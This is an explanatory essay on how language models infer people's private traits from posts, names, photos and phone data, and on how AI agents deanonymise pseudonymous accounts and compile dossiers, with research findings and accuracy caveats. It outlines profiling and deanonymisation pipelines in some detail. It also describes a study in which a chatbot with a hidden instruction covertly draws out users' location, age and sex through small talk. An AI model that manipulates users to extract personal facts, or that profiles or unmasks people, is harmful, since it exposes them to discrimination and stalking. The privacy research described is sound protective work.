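# How language models infer people's private traits and votes, and how this can be used to manipulate them

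## What does it mean to infer a private fact about someone?

Attribute inference means using the available data about a person to work out a fact that the data do not state, such as their health, religion, home town or party preference. Forensic investigators and marketers did this long before chatbots existed, according to *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?*, a systematic review of the older research. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now do it from ordinary writing and photographs.

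Nora, an invented person, lives in Colorado and posts on a gardening forum as "fernhouse". In late September she asks whether to dig up her dahlias now that the first frost has come. She apologises for never answering between Friday evening and Saturday night. In another thread she asks what besides ginger tea might settle her stomach in the mornings. Her posts never give her name, and she would hardly call any of this private. But a reader who puts the posts together may conclude that she lives somewhere high and cold, keeps the Jewish sabbath and is perhaps pregnant. Any of these guesses could be wrong. A Seventh-day Adventist would keep the same hours, and an upset stomach has many possible causes besides pregnancy.

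That is inference, which people often confuse with three other acts. Looking a fact up means finding a record that states it. For example, anyone can request Colorado's voter file, the state's official list of registered voters, and find Nora's party registration in it. Recall means that a language model repeats something about her that it retained from its training text, without searching. Linking, or deanonymisation, means establishing that "fernhouse" and Nora are the same person. The guesses about sabbath and pregnancy can be tied to a woman with a name and an address only after somebody has made that link.

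Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, make most of these distinctions according to the model's role. It serves as a data store when it repeats training text, as an inference engine when it deduces, and as a search engine when it gathers scattered public facts. Their scheme has no separate category for linking. They think researchers have overrated recall because, on their reading of the literature, text that appeared fewer than four times in a model's initial training poses little privacy risk. They find later training on small sets of user data more worrying. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) also suggests that recall is limited, since DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model, produced an average of only 2.9 web addresses and facts without web search. So when a chatbot gives true details about a private person, it has probably looked them up or inferred them. Mireshghallah and Li describe a lookup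 in which ChatGPT's "deep research" mode found the name of someone's cat in a comment in a web page's code, which matters because pet names are common answers to password-recovery questions.

Looking up a fact and inferring it also call for different remedies. Deleting a record stops people from looking it up, but it doesn't stop a model from inferring Nora's religion, which she never published. Few studies of AI and privacy address inference. Mireshghallah and Li sorted 1,322 papers on the subject from 2016 to 2025 and found that 92% dealt with leaks of training data or of users' chats, 5.8% with inference, and 0.2% with the gathering of scattered public facts.

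### The records that already exist

Much of the information used to infer private facts is public by law, at least in the United States. The most important source for political inferences is the voter file, whose contents vary by state. The US Election Assistance Commission's *Voter Roll Privacy* (2024) lists the rules as of January 2023. Colorado gives any member of the public a voter's full name, address, year of birth, party and voting history. North Carolina adds sex and race, and Arizona adds occupation and telephone number. In Massachusetts, even names and addresses are not public. Illinois lets people read the statewide list on a screen at the Board of Elections during office hours, but forbids them to print or copy it. Most states prohibit commercial use.

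No voter file shows whom anyone voted for. "Voting history" means only the list of elections in which a person voted. Nora's entry might show that she registered as a Democrat and voted in 2024. That is a strong clue to whom she chose, but it doesn't prove it, so working out her vote from her registration is also inference.

A cast vote record is the electronic record of the choices on one ballot. Some election offices publish or release these records without voters' names, so the vote is known but the voter is not. Anyone who linked a record to a name would know how that person voted without having to guess. This is called vote revelation. Whether outsiders can do this with real ballots, including Georgia's, depends on how officials keep and publish their records, and has little to do with how well a machine infers people's traits.

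Other offices keep property records, which show who owns a house and often what they paid for it, and court files, which can reveal a divorce, an eviction, a bankruptcy or a conviction. Data brokers, companies that buy and resell personal information, combine such records with consumer data. The help page for LexisNexis Risk Solutions' *Voter Registration Locator Search Source*, one of the sources in a commercial people-search product, lists voter registrations from 23 states and the District of Columbia. Another firm, L2, keeps a national file of more than 217 million registered voters. *217 Million Voters, One Chat Box* (Griffiths, 2026) reports that since September 2026 anyone has been able to query that file in plain English through a chatbot called Voter Count. The chatbot returns only counts and breakdowns, never individual records, so it could give the number of independents in Nora's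 congressional district but could not identify her.

The website VoteRef lets anyone look up individual voters for free. Its owner, the Voter Reference Foundation, collects state voter files and puts them online. *Voter Reference Foundation, LLC v. Torrez* (Tymkovich, 2025), a federal appeals court ruling, lists what the site generally shows: name, birth year, address, registration date and status, party, precinct and the elections in which the person voted. According to the ruling, a third party applied to New Mexico for its voter file in 2021, signed a form promising lawful use, paid $5,378.12 and waited a month. The foundation then bought the data from that party for $15,000. The day after the November 2024 presidential election, 404 Media's *Voted in America?* reported that people could search most states by name and get an answer instantly.

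New Mexico referred the foundation for criminal prosecution, and in 2023 its legislature expressly outlawed posting voters' identifying data online. The appeals court held that the federal National Voter Registration Act overrides these restrictions. Another federal appeals court has since ruled that Hawaii does not have to disclose its list, so the law is unsettled. The foundation makes a serious argument that open rolls let citizens check the work of election officials. It published New Mexico's file together with a complaint that the number of people recorded as voting in 2020 did not match the number of ballots.

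Although every line in the file was already public, putting it online took away what is usually called practical obscurity, the privacy people have because public facts about them are scattered and hard to collect. Justin Sherman, who studies data brokers at Duke University, told 404 Media that "digitizing and aggregating data meaningfully changes the privacy context", and contrasted a filing cabinet in a municipal basement with a searchable private database. This loss affects domestic abuse survivors most. Most states let them hide their addresses from public disclosure, but that protection fails if the state mistakenly includes a protected address in the file it sells. VoteRef, in its disclaimer, tells people with that worry to contact the state. AI agents, programs that search and act over many steps by themselves, make collection even easier. *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka,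 Lermen and colleagues, 2026) describes online privacy as something that the difficulty of collection had always protected.

### How to read an accuracy figure

You can usually check a looked-up fact against the record, whereas an inference has only some probability of being right. The figures that researchers and vendors quote for that probability are easy to misread.

Suppose that 2% of people have some trait, a particular illness for instance. A test gives the right answer for 90% of those who have it and for 90% of those who don't. Run the test on 10,000 people. Of the 200 who have the illness, it flags 180. Of the 9,800 who are free of it, it wrongly flags 980. That makes 1,160 flagged people, of whom only 180 are ill, so a flagged person has about a 16% chance of having the trait. In one line:

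0.9 × 0.02 / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 0.155

Precision is the share of a system's positive answers that are right, here about 16%. Recall is the share of true cases that the system finds, here 90%. (This is unrelated to a model recalling its training text.) The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which comes to 0.26. A vendor could truthfully advertise the same test as "90% accurate", but a program that answers "no" about everybody would be 98% accurate without finding any of the true cases.

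The problem is the base rate, the share of people who have the trait. If half the population had it, the same test would reach a precision of 90%. So at the same error rates, inferences about which of two evenly matched parties someone prefers are much more precise than inferences about a rare disease or a minority religion. Guessing also scores higher when the two options are equally common, at about 0.5.

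Whether 16% is a poor result depends on who is using it. The flag raises the chance that someone is ill from 2% to 16%, and an advertiser may be delighted with one correct guess in six. An employer who quietly turns away everyone the test flags will reject about five healthy people for each ill one. Someone who wants to frighten a whole group may not care about the errors.

### Before language models

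*Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) is the best-known demonstration that private traits can be predicted from trivial online traces. The researchers used the Facebook Likes of 58,466 American volunteers, along with their profiles, survey answers and psychological test scores. They built a table with a row for each person and a column for each of 55,814 Likes, and entered a 1 wherever the person had liked the item. They then used singular-value decomposition, a standard technique, to compress the columns into 100 components, which are roughly patterns of Likes that tend to occur together. For each trait, they fitted a regression to find how much weight to give each component, and tested it on volunteers whose data had not been used to fit it.

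The model scored 95% at telling African Americans from white Americans, 88% at telling gay men from heterosexual men, 85% at telling Democrats from Republicans, and only 60% at telling whether a person's parents had separated before the person turned 21. Some clues had no obvious connection to the trait they predicted. For example, liking curly fries went with high intelligence. Fewer than 5% of the users labelled as gay had liked anything explicitly gay, so the model had to rely on weak hints such as liking Britney Spears, and avoiding the obvious pages would not have hidden much.

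These percentages are values of a measure called AUC, not the share of people the model classified correctly. Here, AUC is the chance that the model's scores put a randomly chosen Democrat and a randomly chosen Republican in the right order. That is easier than judging one person alone. If the scores in each party follow bell curves of equal width and the parties are equal in size, an AUC of 0.85 means that the best dividing line puts about 77% of people on the correct side. AUC also does not reflect the base rate, because every pair contains one member of each group. Only 4.3% of the men in the study's data counted as gay. On the same bell-curve assumption, an AUC of 0.88 allows a cut-off that is right for about 80% of each group, but only about 15% of the men it flagged would be gay. Kosinski and colleagues warned that such predictions could threaten a person's freedom or life "even if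 incorrect".

The Cambridge Analytica affair made the idea notorious. Cambridge Analytica was the brand of SCL, a British political consultancy that worked for American campaigns. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, seized the firm's computers and examined 700 terabytes of data. The ICO (2020) reconstructed what the firm had done in its closing letter to Parliament. In June 2014 SCL signed a contract with the company of Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge academic who ran a personality quiz app on Facebook. About 300,000 people used the app, which also collected data about their friends, up to 87 million people worldwide by Facebook's estimate. SCL eventually received data on about 30 million American voters. Kogan's company and SCL matched these people by name, date of birth and location to voter files and consumer data that SCL already held. SCL then computed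 scores for partisanship and other traits, and used them to find clusters of similar people whom campaigns could target with advertising.

The firm's marketing promised "over 5,000 data points per individual on 230 million adult Americans", which the ICO thought may have been an exaggeration. Documents from September 2015 showed about 50 data points each on 160 million people from voter files, about 500 from one set of consumer data, and 3,000 on 100 million people from another. The personality inventories amounted to ten data points each on 30 million people. The ICO found no secret technology, and SCL mostly used free, widely available software. Its predictions were probably much less accurate for new people than for those whose data had trained the models, and some of its own staff doubted them. Investigators could not establish which of Kogan's data, if any, went into a particular part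 of a campaign. The firm did build files on people, but there is little evidence that they were accurate.

In 2017, David Carroll, an American, asked SCL for the data it held on him. SCL sent him a little of his file, including predictions of his political stance, according to ITPro's *Cambridge Analytica owner fined £15k for ignoring data access request*. When he asked for the data behind the predictions, SCL ignored him.

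Both the Facebook study and SCL's scores depended on people whose traits the modellers already knew, because a program had to learn from their data what each Like predicted. Language models have removed that step. Mireshghallah and Li note that a user with little technical skill can use an off-the-shelf model to infer personal attributes directly from text.

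## How does a language model infer traits from ordinary text, photos and phone data?

During training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of books, news articles, forum threads and web pages. To predict well, it has to learn which words go with which places, ages, jobs and beliefs. Anyone can then give the model a stranger's writing and ask what the writing suggests about its author. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), the founding study of this ability, describes a commuter who complains about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn". GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers at some junctions have to turn right from the left-hand lane.

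### From clues to a ranked guess

Here is an invented post from a parenting forum in 2026:

> Missed the outer circle again, so the wee one was late for nursery. Takes me back to the week my Standard Grades finished, when the whole school stayed on to watch the Brazil game.

The post doesn't mention the writer's town or age, so a model first has to pick out the distinctive details and then recall what they are associated with. People say "wee" mostly in Scotland and Northern Ireland. Standard Grades were exams that Scottish pupils took at 15 or 16, until 2013. Passengers on Glasgow's circular underground railway call its two tracks the inner and outer circle, but Birmingham also has a bus route called the Outer Circle. Scotland played Brazil at the 1990 and 1998 World Cups, both while Standard Grades were in use.

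The model then combines the clues. The exams suggest a Scottish school, which makes Glasgow more likely than Birmingham. The 1998 match fits better than the 1990 one because it began at half past four, British time, when a school could easily have kept its pupils on, while the 1990 match kicked off in the evening. Someone who finished Standard Grades in June 1998 is now 43 or 44, while someone who finished them in 1990 is about 52 and less likely to have a child at nursery. The best guess is therefore a person of 43 or 44 in Glasgow, with Birmingham as the second choice for the place and 52 for the age.

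How sure to be depends on how many people fit each guess. Birmingham has about 1.8 times as many people as Glasgow. Suppose that 80% of Glaswegians in their forties sat Standard Grades, that 0.5% of Birmingham people of that age did, and that both mention an outer circle equally often. The odds of Glasgow against Birmingham are then:

0.8 × 1 : 0.005 × 1.8 ≈ 89 : 1

The word "wee" adds almost nothing, because a Scot who moved to Birmingham would probably still say it. Anyone who counts it as a separate clue will be too sure of Glasgow. A language model normally reaches a similar ranking through learned associations rather than by doing this calculation, and the reasons it writes out may not accurately describe how it did so.

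A model infers traits from photographs in much the same way, after identifying details it can reason about, such as a road sign, a school crest or the shape of an electrical socket. *MultiPriv* (2025), which tested more than 50 models that take both images and text, found that privacy risk came mainly from the models' reasoning rather than from perception alone. According to research summarised in *Rethinking Visual Privacy* (2026), several harmless pictures can reveal more together than any of them does separately.

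### Why the model needs no labelled examples

Older programs that read names or text needed labelled examples, meaning data from people with known traits, as did the program that Kosinski and colleagues built for Facebook Likes. In *Predicting Race and Ethnicity From the Sequence of Characters in a Name*, Sood and Laohaprapanon (2018) trained a neural network on Florida's voter file, which lists voters' race. The network learned which sequences of letters go with which group, and reached a precision of 0.83 and a recall of 0.84 on names outside its training data. To predict religion, they would have needed a new list of names labelled by religion. Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* that all author-profiling methods before large language models depended on labelled examples, and that the public collections of these examples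 covered only one or two traits, commonly age and sex.

Language models pick up these associations from their general training. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (Dasanaike, 2026) calls this "world knowledge". The training text often mentions people's full names alongside their ethnicity, religion or nationality, just as it mentions hook turns alongside Melbourne. This would explain why, in Dasanaike's tests, models also got useful information from first names and from surnames too rare for official tables.

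A language model's general training often works as well as training for a specific trait. In a 2018 contest to tell the sex of Twitter users from their posts, the best program learned from 3,000 labelled accounts and was right 82.2% of the time. Staab and colleagues gave GPT-4 no examples, and it was right for 90.2% of 1,900 accounts. The comparison is rough because they could not get the contest's test set and drew the accounts from its training data instead. They also found that GPT-4 almost matched classifiers trained on about 100,000 American census records at predicting a person's place of birth, income and sex from their other answers. A snooper can therefore skip the slow and expensive work of collecting training data and lose little accuracy.

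### How often the guesses are right

For their main experiment, Staab and colleagues collected 520 public Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments, written between 2012 and early 2016. They chose forums where people were likely to reveal something about themselves. They read the profiles and recorded whatever they could work out about eight attributes: age, sex, education, occupation, income, relationship status, current location and place of birth. They then gave the same comments to nine language models, and each model made three ranked guesses for each attribute.

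GPT-4's first guess matched the human answer 85.5% of the time (top-1 accuracy), and one of its three guesses matched 95.2% of the time (top-3 accuracy). An age counted as right if it was within five years. Two people spent about 112 hours on the labelling, which would cost roughly $2,250 at $20 an hour. GPT-4 took 27.5 minutes and cost about $20. A detective could always have done this to one person, but GPT-4 is cheap enough that anyone could do it to thousands. The models were not reciting old Reddit threads from memory, because they almost never produced the real endings of comments when researchers gave them the beginnings.

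The 85.5% score covers only the answers the researchers were confident enough to use, which were 1,066 of a possible 4,160 (eight attributes for each of 520 people), or about 26%. It measures how often GPT-4 agreed with people where people could find an answer, so it is a poor guide to how often GPT-4 would be right about a random user's income. About a quarter of all the labels were also at the easiest level, where the user had practically stated the fact. No Reddit user confirmed any of the labels. A second researcher labelled about a quarter of the data and agreed with the first on 222 of 246 answers, but both could have made the same mistakes.

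Yukhymenko and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing the people. They wrote 300 profiles with GPT-4's help and had language models play these characters in simulated Reddit threads. The resulting 7,823 comments form SynthPAI, a public test with known answers. Forty volunteers who tried to tell its comments from real ones were right 51.9% of the time, barely better than chance. Of the 18 models tested, GPT-4 inferred the characters' traits most accurately, at 76%. It did worse than on real profiles partly because real users sometimes state their age or town outright, which the invented ones avoided.

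In SynthPAI, human labels matched the invented people's true attributes 83% of the time before any correction. The researchers then threw out the wrong labels, so the finished test covers only facts that a human reader inferred correctly. It leaves out posts that mislead everyone, which also exist in real life. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), a survey of the field, still treats measuring profiling ability as an open problem, because researchers can't ethically assemble a large dataset of real users and their true private traits, and invented users may not behave like real ones.

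A chatbot can also draw out private facts through conversation. Staab and colleagues built one that acted as a pleasant conversation partner but had a hidden instruction to find out the user's location, age and sex. It told small stories about itself and asked harmless questions, such as ones about favourite beers or local traffic. GPT-4 played both the chatbot and, for ethical reasons, the users, who were 20 invented people instructed not to reveal these facts. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot's first guess was right 59.2% of the time (60.3% for location, 49.6% for age and 67.9% for sex). A random guess at sex would be right about half the time. The location result is the most impressive. Real people might reveal more than these simulated users, or might stop answering.

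### From one post to a whole account

An active Reddit account may contain hundreds of comments, most of them irrelevant and some contradictory. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoProfiler, a system built to deal with this. It doesn't need to be told which attributes to look for. It divides the work among four agents, each a language model with its own instructions. The strategist decides what to do next. The retriever downloads posts in batches of ten, and the extractor suggests attributes, each with its evidence and a confidence score from 1 to 5. The summarizer adds these to the profile and sorts out duplicates and contradictions. The cycle continues until no posts are left.

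Du and colleagues ran the system with GPT-4 on 250 very active Reddit users, who averaged 857 posts and comments each. It inferred an average of 86 attributes per person, more than half of them about sensitive matters such as health or family. In one example, it estimated a man's height from his worry about fitting into a small sports car. Profiling a Twitter account, which has less text, took about 30 seconds and cost $0.59, while a person would need about an hour.

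The table shows the percentage of first guesses that were right in tests by Staab and colleagues, Yukhymenko and colleagues, and Du and colleagues. The second and third columns of figures come from tests that used the same simple method as the original Reddit study.

| Attribute | GPT-4, real Reddit users | GPT-4, SynthPAI | GPT-5, SynthPAI | GPT-5 in AutoProfiler, SynthPAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
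| Sex | 97.8 | 92.8 | 93.2 | 95.7 |
| Place of birth | 92.7 | 88.0 | 89.4 | 94.8 |
| Relationship status | 91.5 | 79.2 | 81.5 | 92.5 |
| Current location | 86.2 | 80.0 | 84.5 | 89.7 |
| Age | 78.3 | 69.4 | 71.9 | 84.8 |
| Occupation | 71.6 | 73.9 | 78.2 | 97.5 |
| Education | 67.8 | 73.0 | 75.2 | 83.5 |
| Income bracket | 62.5 | 66.7 | 68.4 | 78.9 |

Replacing GPT-4 with GPT-5 raised the average score on SynthPAI only from 78% to 80%. AutoProfiler raised it to 87% with GPT-4 and 90% with GPT-5, so how the work was organised mattered more than using the newer model. SynthPAI was public before GPT-5 came out, so it may have been in GPT-5's training data, which would inflate GPT-5's scores.

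The evidence from real accounts is weaker. Two of the researchers checked 1,000 of the Reddit attributes against the posts and found almost no mistakes, but they had no true answers to compare with, so the check shows only that the conclusions were reasonable given what people had written. For academics and doctoral students on Twitter, the researchers found true answers on public homepages. The six models they tried got between 83% and 91% of these attributes right, even after software had masked names, places and organisations in the tweets. All of these results apply to people who post a lot, since a handful of comments gives a model little to work with.

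Du and colleagues also tried to identify Reddit users by hand. They entered the inferred attributes of the ten users whose profiles seemed most identifying into LinkedIn's search filters, which left fewer than five candidates for each user. For one user, location, occupation, education and sex narrowed the candidates to a single person, whose age and language also matched. That user's profile also included their marital status and a past family trauma, which could now be linked to a probable name.

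### Ethnicity from a name

A name can be enough for an inference even when a person has never posted anything. Where a voter file doesn't give race, as in Colorado, American researchers usually fill the gap with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG, which combines two official statistics:

P(race | surname, county) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(county | race)

The first term on the right is the share of people with that surname who belong to each racial group. The second is the share of each group's members who live in that county. The method multiplies them, scales the results to add up to 1, and picks the group with the largest result. The Census Bureau publishes only names that occur at least 100 times, and *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026) found that this cutoff excludes a disproportionate number of names from immigrant communities.

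Dasanaike (2026), in *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, gave language models names and counties from the Florida and North Carolina voter files and asked for each person's race. Voters in both states report their own race, so the answers could be checked against self-reported data. The paper's summary reports an accuracy of up to 84.7%, against 68.2% for BISG, but the two figures come from different tests. The 84.7% comes from a sample of 300 Floridians on which BISG scored 79.8%. On the main Florida sample of 10,000, Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 83.8% and BISG 68.2%, but BISG was given only surnames while Gemini was given full names. When Dasanaike's October paper gave BISG first and middle names too, its score rose to 78.0%. On this fairer comparison, the language model leads by about six points in Florida and five in North Carolina.

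Most of that lead comes from Black and Asian American voters. Gemini correctly identified 81.7% of Black voters in Florida, against 67.0% for BISG with full names, but BISG identified a larger share of white voters. The samples contained equal numbers from four groups. In a mostly white electorate, the same error rates would make a larger share of the "Black" and "Asian" labels wrong, because there would be more white voters to mislabel for every Black or Asian voter. Gemini was probably not relying on memorised records of individual voters, since language models also beat BISG on the voter files of Alabama and South Carolina, which nobody has posted publicly.

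Newer models are not always better at inferring race. Dasanaike compared 35 models at their lowest reasoning settings. GPT-6 Luna did worse than the much older GPT-4o in all four states, and only Gemini 3.8 Flash beat the full-name version of BISG in all four. More reasoning can also reduce accuracy. GPT-5.4 mini got 73% of a balanced sample right with reasoning off, but 33% with reasoning turned up, when it labelled 91% of the sample as white.

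Language models make a bigger difference outside the United States, in places where no government publishes tables of names by group. Lebanon's voter file, which is not readily available online, records each person's religious sect. Given names and localities, Gemini identified the right sect among the seven largest for 66.5% of voters, compared with 14% by chance. Any model's accuracy is limited by how much a name reveals. Gemini was right about 97.2% of Armenian Orthodox voters, whose names are distinctive, but only 34.2% of Greek Catholics, who share naming customs with other Christians. In India, a language model given names from land records in Bihar identified the right one of four official caste categories 75.3% of the time. Accuracy fell to 57.7% for village leaders in Rajasthan, whose names less often carry caste markers.

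### What a phone gives away

Phones hold much more personal information than people post on forums, and their owners can check whether a model's guesses are right. For *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026), Radway, Robert and colleagues built an app called Priva-See and paid 465 Americans to install it. With their permission, the app read their calendars, contacts, current location and ten photos, as well as reminders on iPhones. It selected photos that were likely to be sensitive, giving priority to screenshots, favourites and folders with words like "private" in their names. Two open models from Meta's Llama 3 family then drew conclusions about each person from this data, and the system showed that person the five that seemed most sensitive, specific and likely to be true.

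The owners rated 48.8% of these conclusions accurate, 16.7% somewhat accurate, 13.1% somewhat inaccurate and 17.8% extremely inaccurate, and had no clear view of the rest. Some of the accurate conclusions were very private. The app correctly told one person that they had attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and took Concerta for it. It also took an ultrasound appointment in a calendar as a sign of pregnancy, and guessed that someone was a Mormon from the organisations listed in their contacts. About 8.5% of the conclusions concerned medical conditions, 4.5% religion and 2.4% politics.

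Some of these successes were easier than they look. The app must have read one person's car insurance policy number from a document rather than inferred it. Nearly a quarter of the conclusions were about the user "or someone close to them", which is easy to get right if the user has a large family. Radway and colleagues compare their result with an earlier finding that major data brokers identified age group and sex correctly only 24.4% of the time, but the brokers had to answer a fixed question, while Priva-See could choose what to say. However, the app used older models and had about three minutes per person, and a large company could use far more photos and computing power. The researchers therefore regard their accuracy figures as a lower limit, which is plausible, though they didn't test a stronger system.

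A third of the mistakes that participants explained were wrong assumptions about income. The app tended to treat people in rich neighbourhoods as rich, and the study had unusually many low-income participants. Another 18.7% were out of date or otherwise wrong about time. In 11.9%, the fact was true of somebody else. One user appeared to own or ride a horse, but the person in the photos was the user's daughter. Mistakes like these still expose something about a relative who never agreed to install the app.

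### Stereotypes and confident mistakes

Inference relies on what is typical, so it tends to be wrong about people who differ from others with the same clues. Examples are the Scot who moved to Birmingham and a Black voter in a prosperous white suburb, whom BISG is especially likely to label white because it gives so much weight to the neighbourhood. Dasanaike found that language models roughly halved this tendency for Black voters in three states, but did not reduce it for Hispanic voters. Where names overlap between groups, the models tend to choose the largest group. In a sample of Costa Rican voters, Gemini classified 0.2% as Indigenous, while the census figure is 2.4%. Such a mistake might protect someone from a persecutor looking for members of a minority, but it would harm them if a health service used the guesses to decide where to offer help.

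*The Personalization Mirage* (2026), a study of how models make up facts about their users, sorts a model's claims into four kinds. In the parenting example, the post states that the writer has a child at nursery, and it is a reasonable inference that the writer went to school in Scotland. Assuming that the writer is a mother because the post is about taking a child to nursery is a stereotype, and claiming that the writer has two children would be a fabrication. All four can be stated with confidence in the same paragraph, and a reader who can't see the original post can't tell them apart. Priva-See clearly stereotyped a user when it judged from a neighbourhood's voting history that the user was probably a Democrat. It then took the area's reputation for diversity as evidence that the user might be involved in the LGBTQ+ community. It would have described a neighbour with opposite views the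 same way.

The confidence that models report is a poor guide to which of their guesses are right. AutoProfiler rated its confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 98% of its Reddit inferences, so the score did little to separate strong guesses from weak ones. In Dasanaike's Florida test, GPT-4o's probabilities for its answers were too high, and differed from its actual success rate by 16 percentage points on average, compared with 10 for BISG.

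A wrong guess can do as much damage as a right one. If an employer passes over Nora because a model infers that she is pregnant, she loses the job whether or not she is. Some of Radway and colleagues' participants feared harm from wrong guesses. One, whose income the app had overestimated, did not want "the IRS, or some home invader" to make the same mistake. Participants felt comfortable with 66% of the app's accurate conclusions but only 27% of its extremely inaccurate ones. They could see these conclusions and object to them, but people whom an advertiser or employer profiles this way usually never see the guess, so they cannot correct it.

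## How does AI assemble a file on a named person?

A few ordinary facts can single out one person in a whole country. Take 330 million people, roughly the population of the United States. Suppose that someone lives in a city that holds 1 in 1,000 of them, has a job that 1 in 500 people do, and shares a birth year and sex with 1 in 120. If these facts are independent, meaning that none of them makes another more or less likely, the number of people who fit them all is about:

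330,000,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/500 × 1/120 = 5.5

Knowing the person's city narrows the candidates to 330,000. Adding their job narrows the candidates to 660, and adding their birth year and sex leaves five or six. One more clue, such as the breed of their dog, may be enough to identify the person.

Real facts are seldom independent. If the person is a petroleum engineer in an oil town, perhaps 1 in 50 people there do the same job, and 55 people fit instead of five or six. In a city with almost no oil industry, where only 1 in 5,000 do it, the same calculation gives 0.55, so anyone who fits is probably the right person. The calculation should use how common the job is in that city, and how common the birth year and sex are among the people there who do it. Nora's sabbath is also related to where she lives. Strictly observant Jews don't drive on the sabbath, so most of them live within walking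 distance of a synagogue. Someone who knows only that Nora lives in Colorado therefore learns a great deal from her sabbath, including which neighbourhoods to search, while someone who already knows that she lives beside an Orthodox synagogue learns less.

Inferred facts can also be wrong, and one wrong fact removes the right person from the list. If AutoProfiler's mistakes are independent, then at the accuracy it reached with GPT-5 on invented profiles, it would get location, occupation, sex and age all right for only about 71% of people. An age that is right only to within five years covers eleven birth years, which would leave about 60 candidates in the first example.

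Exact facts from official records are far more useful for identifying someone. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites Latanya Sweeney's finding that a ZIP code, a date of birth and a sex are enough to single out 87% of Americans. Over an 80-year span there are about 58,000 combinations of sex and birth date, so in a ZIP code with 8,000 residents, most people have a combination that no one else there shares.

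### Linking a pseudonym to a name

Until recently, linking accounts on a large scale required structured data, such as tables of ratings. In the best-known case, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched supposedly anonymous Netflix ratings to public profiles on the film website IMDb, using only a few films per person. Forum posts aren't structured this way, so an investigator had to read them, which could take hours for each account. Lermen and colleagues tested whether language models could do the reading.

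The system works in four stages. First, a language model reads an account's posts and writes a short description of the author's work, interests and habits. The system then converts each description into a long list of numbers, so that similar descriptions get similar numbers, and uses these to shortlist up to 100 candidates from thousands. A more capable model compares the shortlisted people with the target in detail and picks one or none. Finally, the system scores its confidence in the match. The operator can set a minimum score, and a higher minimum produces fewer but more reliable names. Because the system weighs all the details together, one wrong detail doesn't necessarily rule out the right person.

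To know the right answers without exposing anyone, the researchers built three datasets:

- They found 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had linked to them from Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. A model removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts. The system then had to find each person's account among about 89,000.
- They took 9,781 Reddit users who had discussed films both in the main film forum and in a more specialised one, and treated each user's activity in the two places as separate accounts. The system could use only the opinions about films.
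- They cut the comment histories of 5,000 Reddit users in two, with a year's gap between the halves, and had the system match each earlier half to the later one among 10,000 candidates.

The system found up to 68% of its targets at 90% precision. The Netflix method, which the researchers adapted to the same data, found almost nobody. Most of the improvement on the Hacker News data came from the detailed comparison. At 99% precision, shortlisting alone found 4.4% of people, and adding the comparison raised this to 45.1%.

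The 68% figure depends on favourable conditions. In the Hacker News test, the system reached it with 1,000 candidates, but recall fell to about 55% with all 89,000. Extrapolating to a million candidates gives roughly 45%. On the film forums, recall was only 8.5%, again at 90% precision. It ranged from 3.1% for users who had mentioned one film in both places to 48.1% for those who had mentioned ten or more. So someone who posts only a little under a pseudonym is still fairly hard to find, at least if they keep to one subject.

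The people in the Hacker News test were also easier to find than most, as Lermen and colleagues acknowledge. They had publicly linked their accounts to their real names, so they probably hadn't been careful about what they wrote. And every target in the main tests had a match among the candidates, whereas someone who searches for Nora's forum account doesn't know whether she has one. This changes the precision:

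precision = πT / (πT + πW + (1 − π)F)

π is the share of targets who have a match. Among those targets, T is the share for whom the system finds the match, and W is the share for whom it names the wrong person. F is the share of targets without a match for whom the system names someone anyway. Suppose T is 55%, W is 6% and F is 5%. If every target has a match, precision is 90%. If only one in ten has a match, precision drops to 52%, so almost half of the names the system gives are wrong.

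The researchers found that a stricter minimum score could solve this. They calculated that the system would still find about 9% of the targets who had a match, at 90% precision, even if only one target in 10,000 had one. But to keep that precision when matches are so rare, the system could wrongly name someone for only about one unmatched target in a million. Their data included 5,000 unmatched targets, which is far too few to show an error rate that low.

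In a separate experiment, Lermen and colleagues gave AI agents descriptions of 338 Hacker News users, with direct identifiers removed, and let the agents search the open web. These users, too, had published their real names. The agents correctly identified 226 of them and named the wrong person for 25. Each search cost between $1 and $4.

The only people in the study who were really anonymous were scientists whom Anthropic, the company behind Claude, had interviewed about their use of AI. Anthropic published 125 transcripts after removing some identifying details. CyberScoop, a security news site, reported that the system identified 9 of the 125. But the system searched for only the 33 who had talked about their past research, so its success rate was about 27%. It named 11 people, and the researchers judged nine of the names to be right by comparing the transcripts with published work. No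 scientist confirmed a match. Scientists are easier to identify than most people because research papers carry their authors' names and describe distinctive projects. An earlier study that Lermen and colleagues cite found that even the best models struggled to identify people in anonymised court decisions.

### From a name to a dossier

A dossier is a file on one named person, compiled from many separate sources. The searcher usually starts with the name and wants to know everything else. In one test in *Profiling for Pennies*, a single request containing only a person's name produced partial email addresses and phone numbers, a reconstruction of the person's education and career, and a list of collaborators.

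More elaborate agents repeatedly search, read and decide what to look for next. *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* (2026) describes a harmless one that compiles files on what scholars' research has achieved. In each of up to 25 rounds, the agent plans its next objective, then searches five research databases and the web. It then assembles the file, and a separate step checks for gaps, duplicates, contradictions and weak sources. The most important step is finding the pages that identify the scholar, such as a university homepage. If the agent picks a namesake's page, the mistake spreads to every publication, grant and summary in the file. People with common names are therefore harder to profile, and their files are more likely to be partly about someone else.

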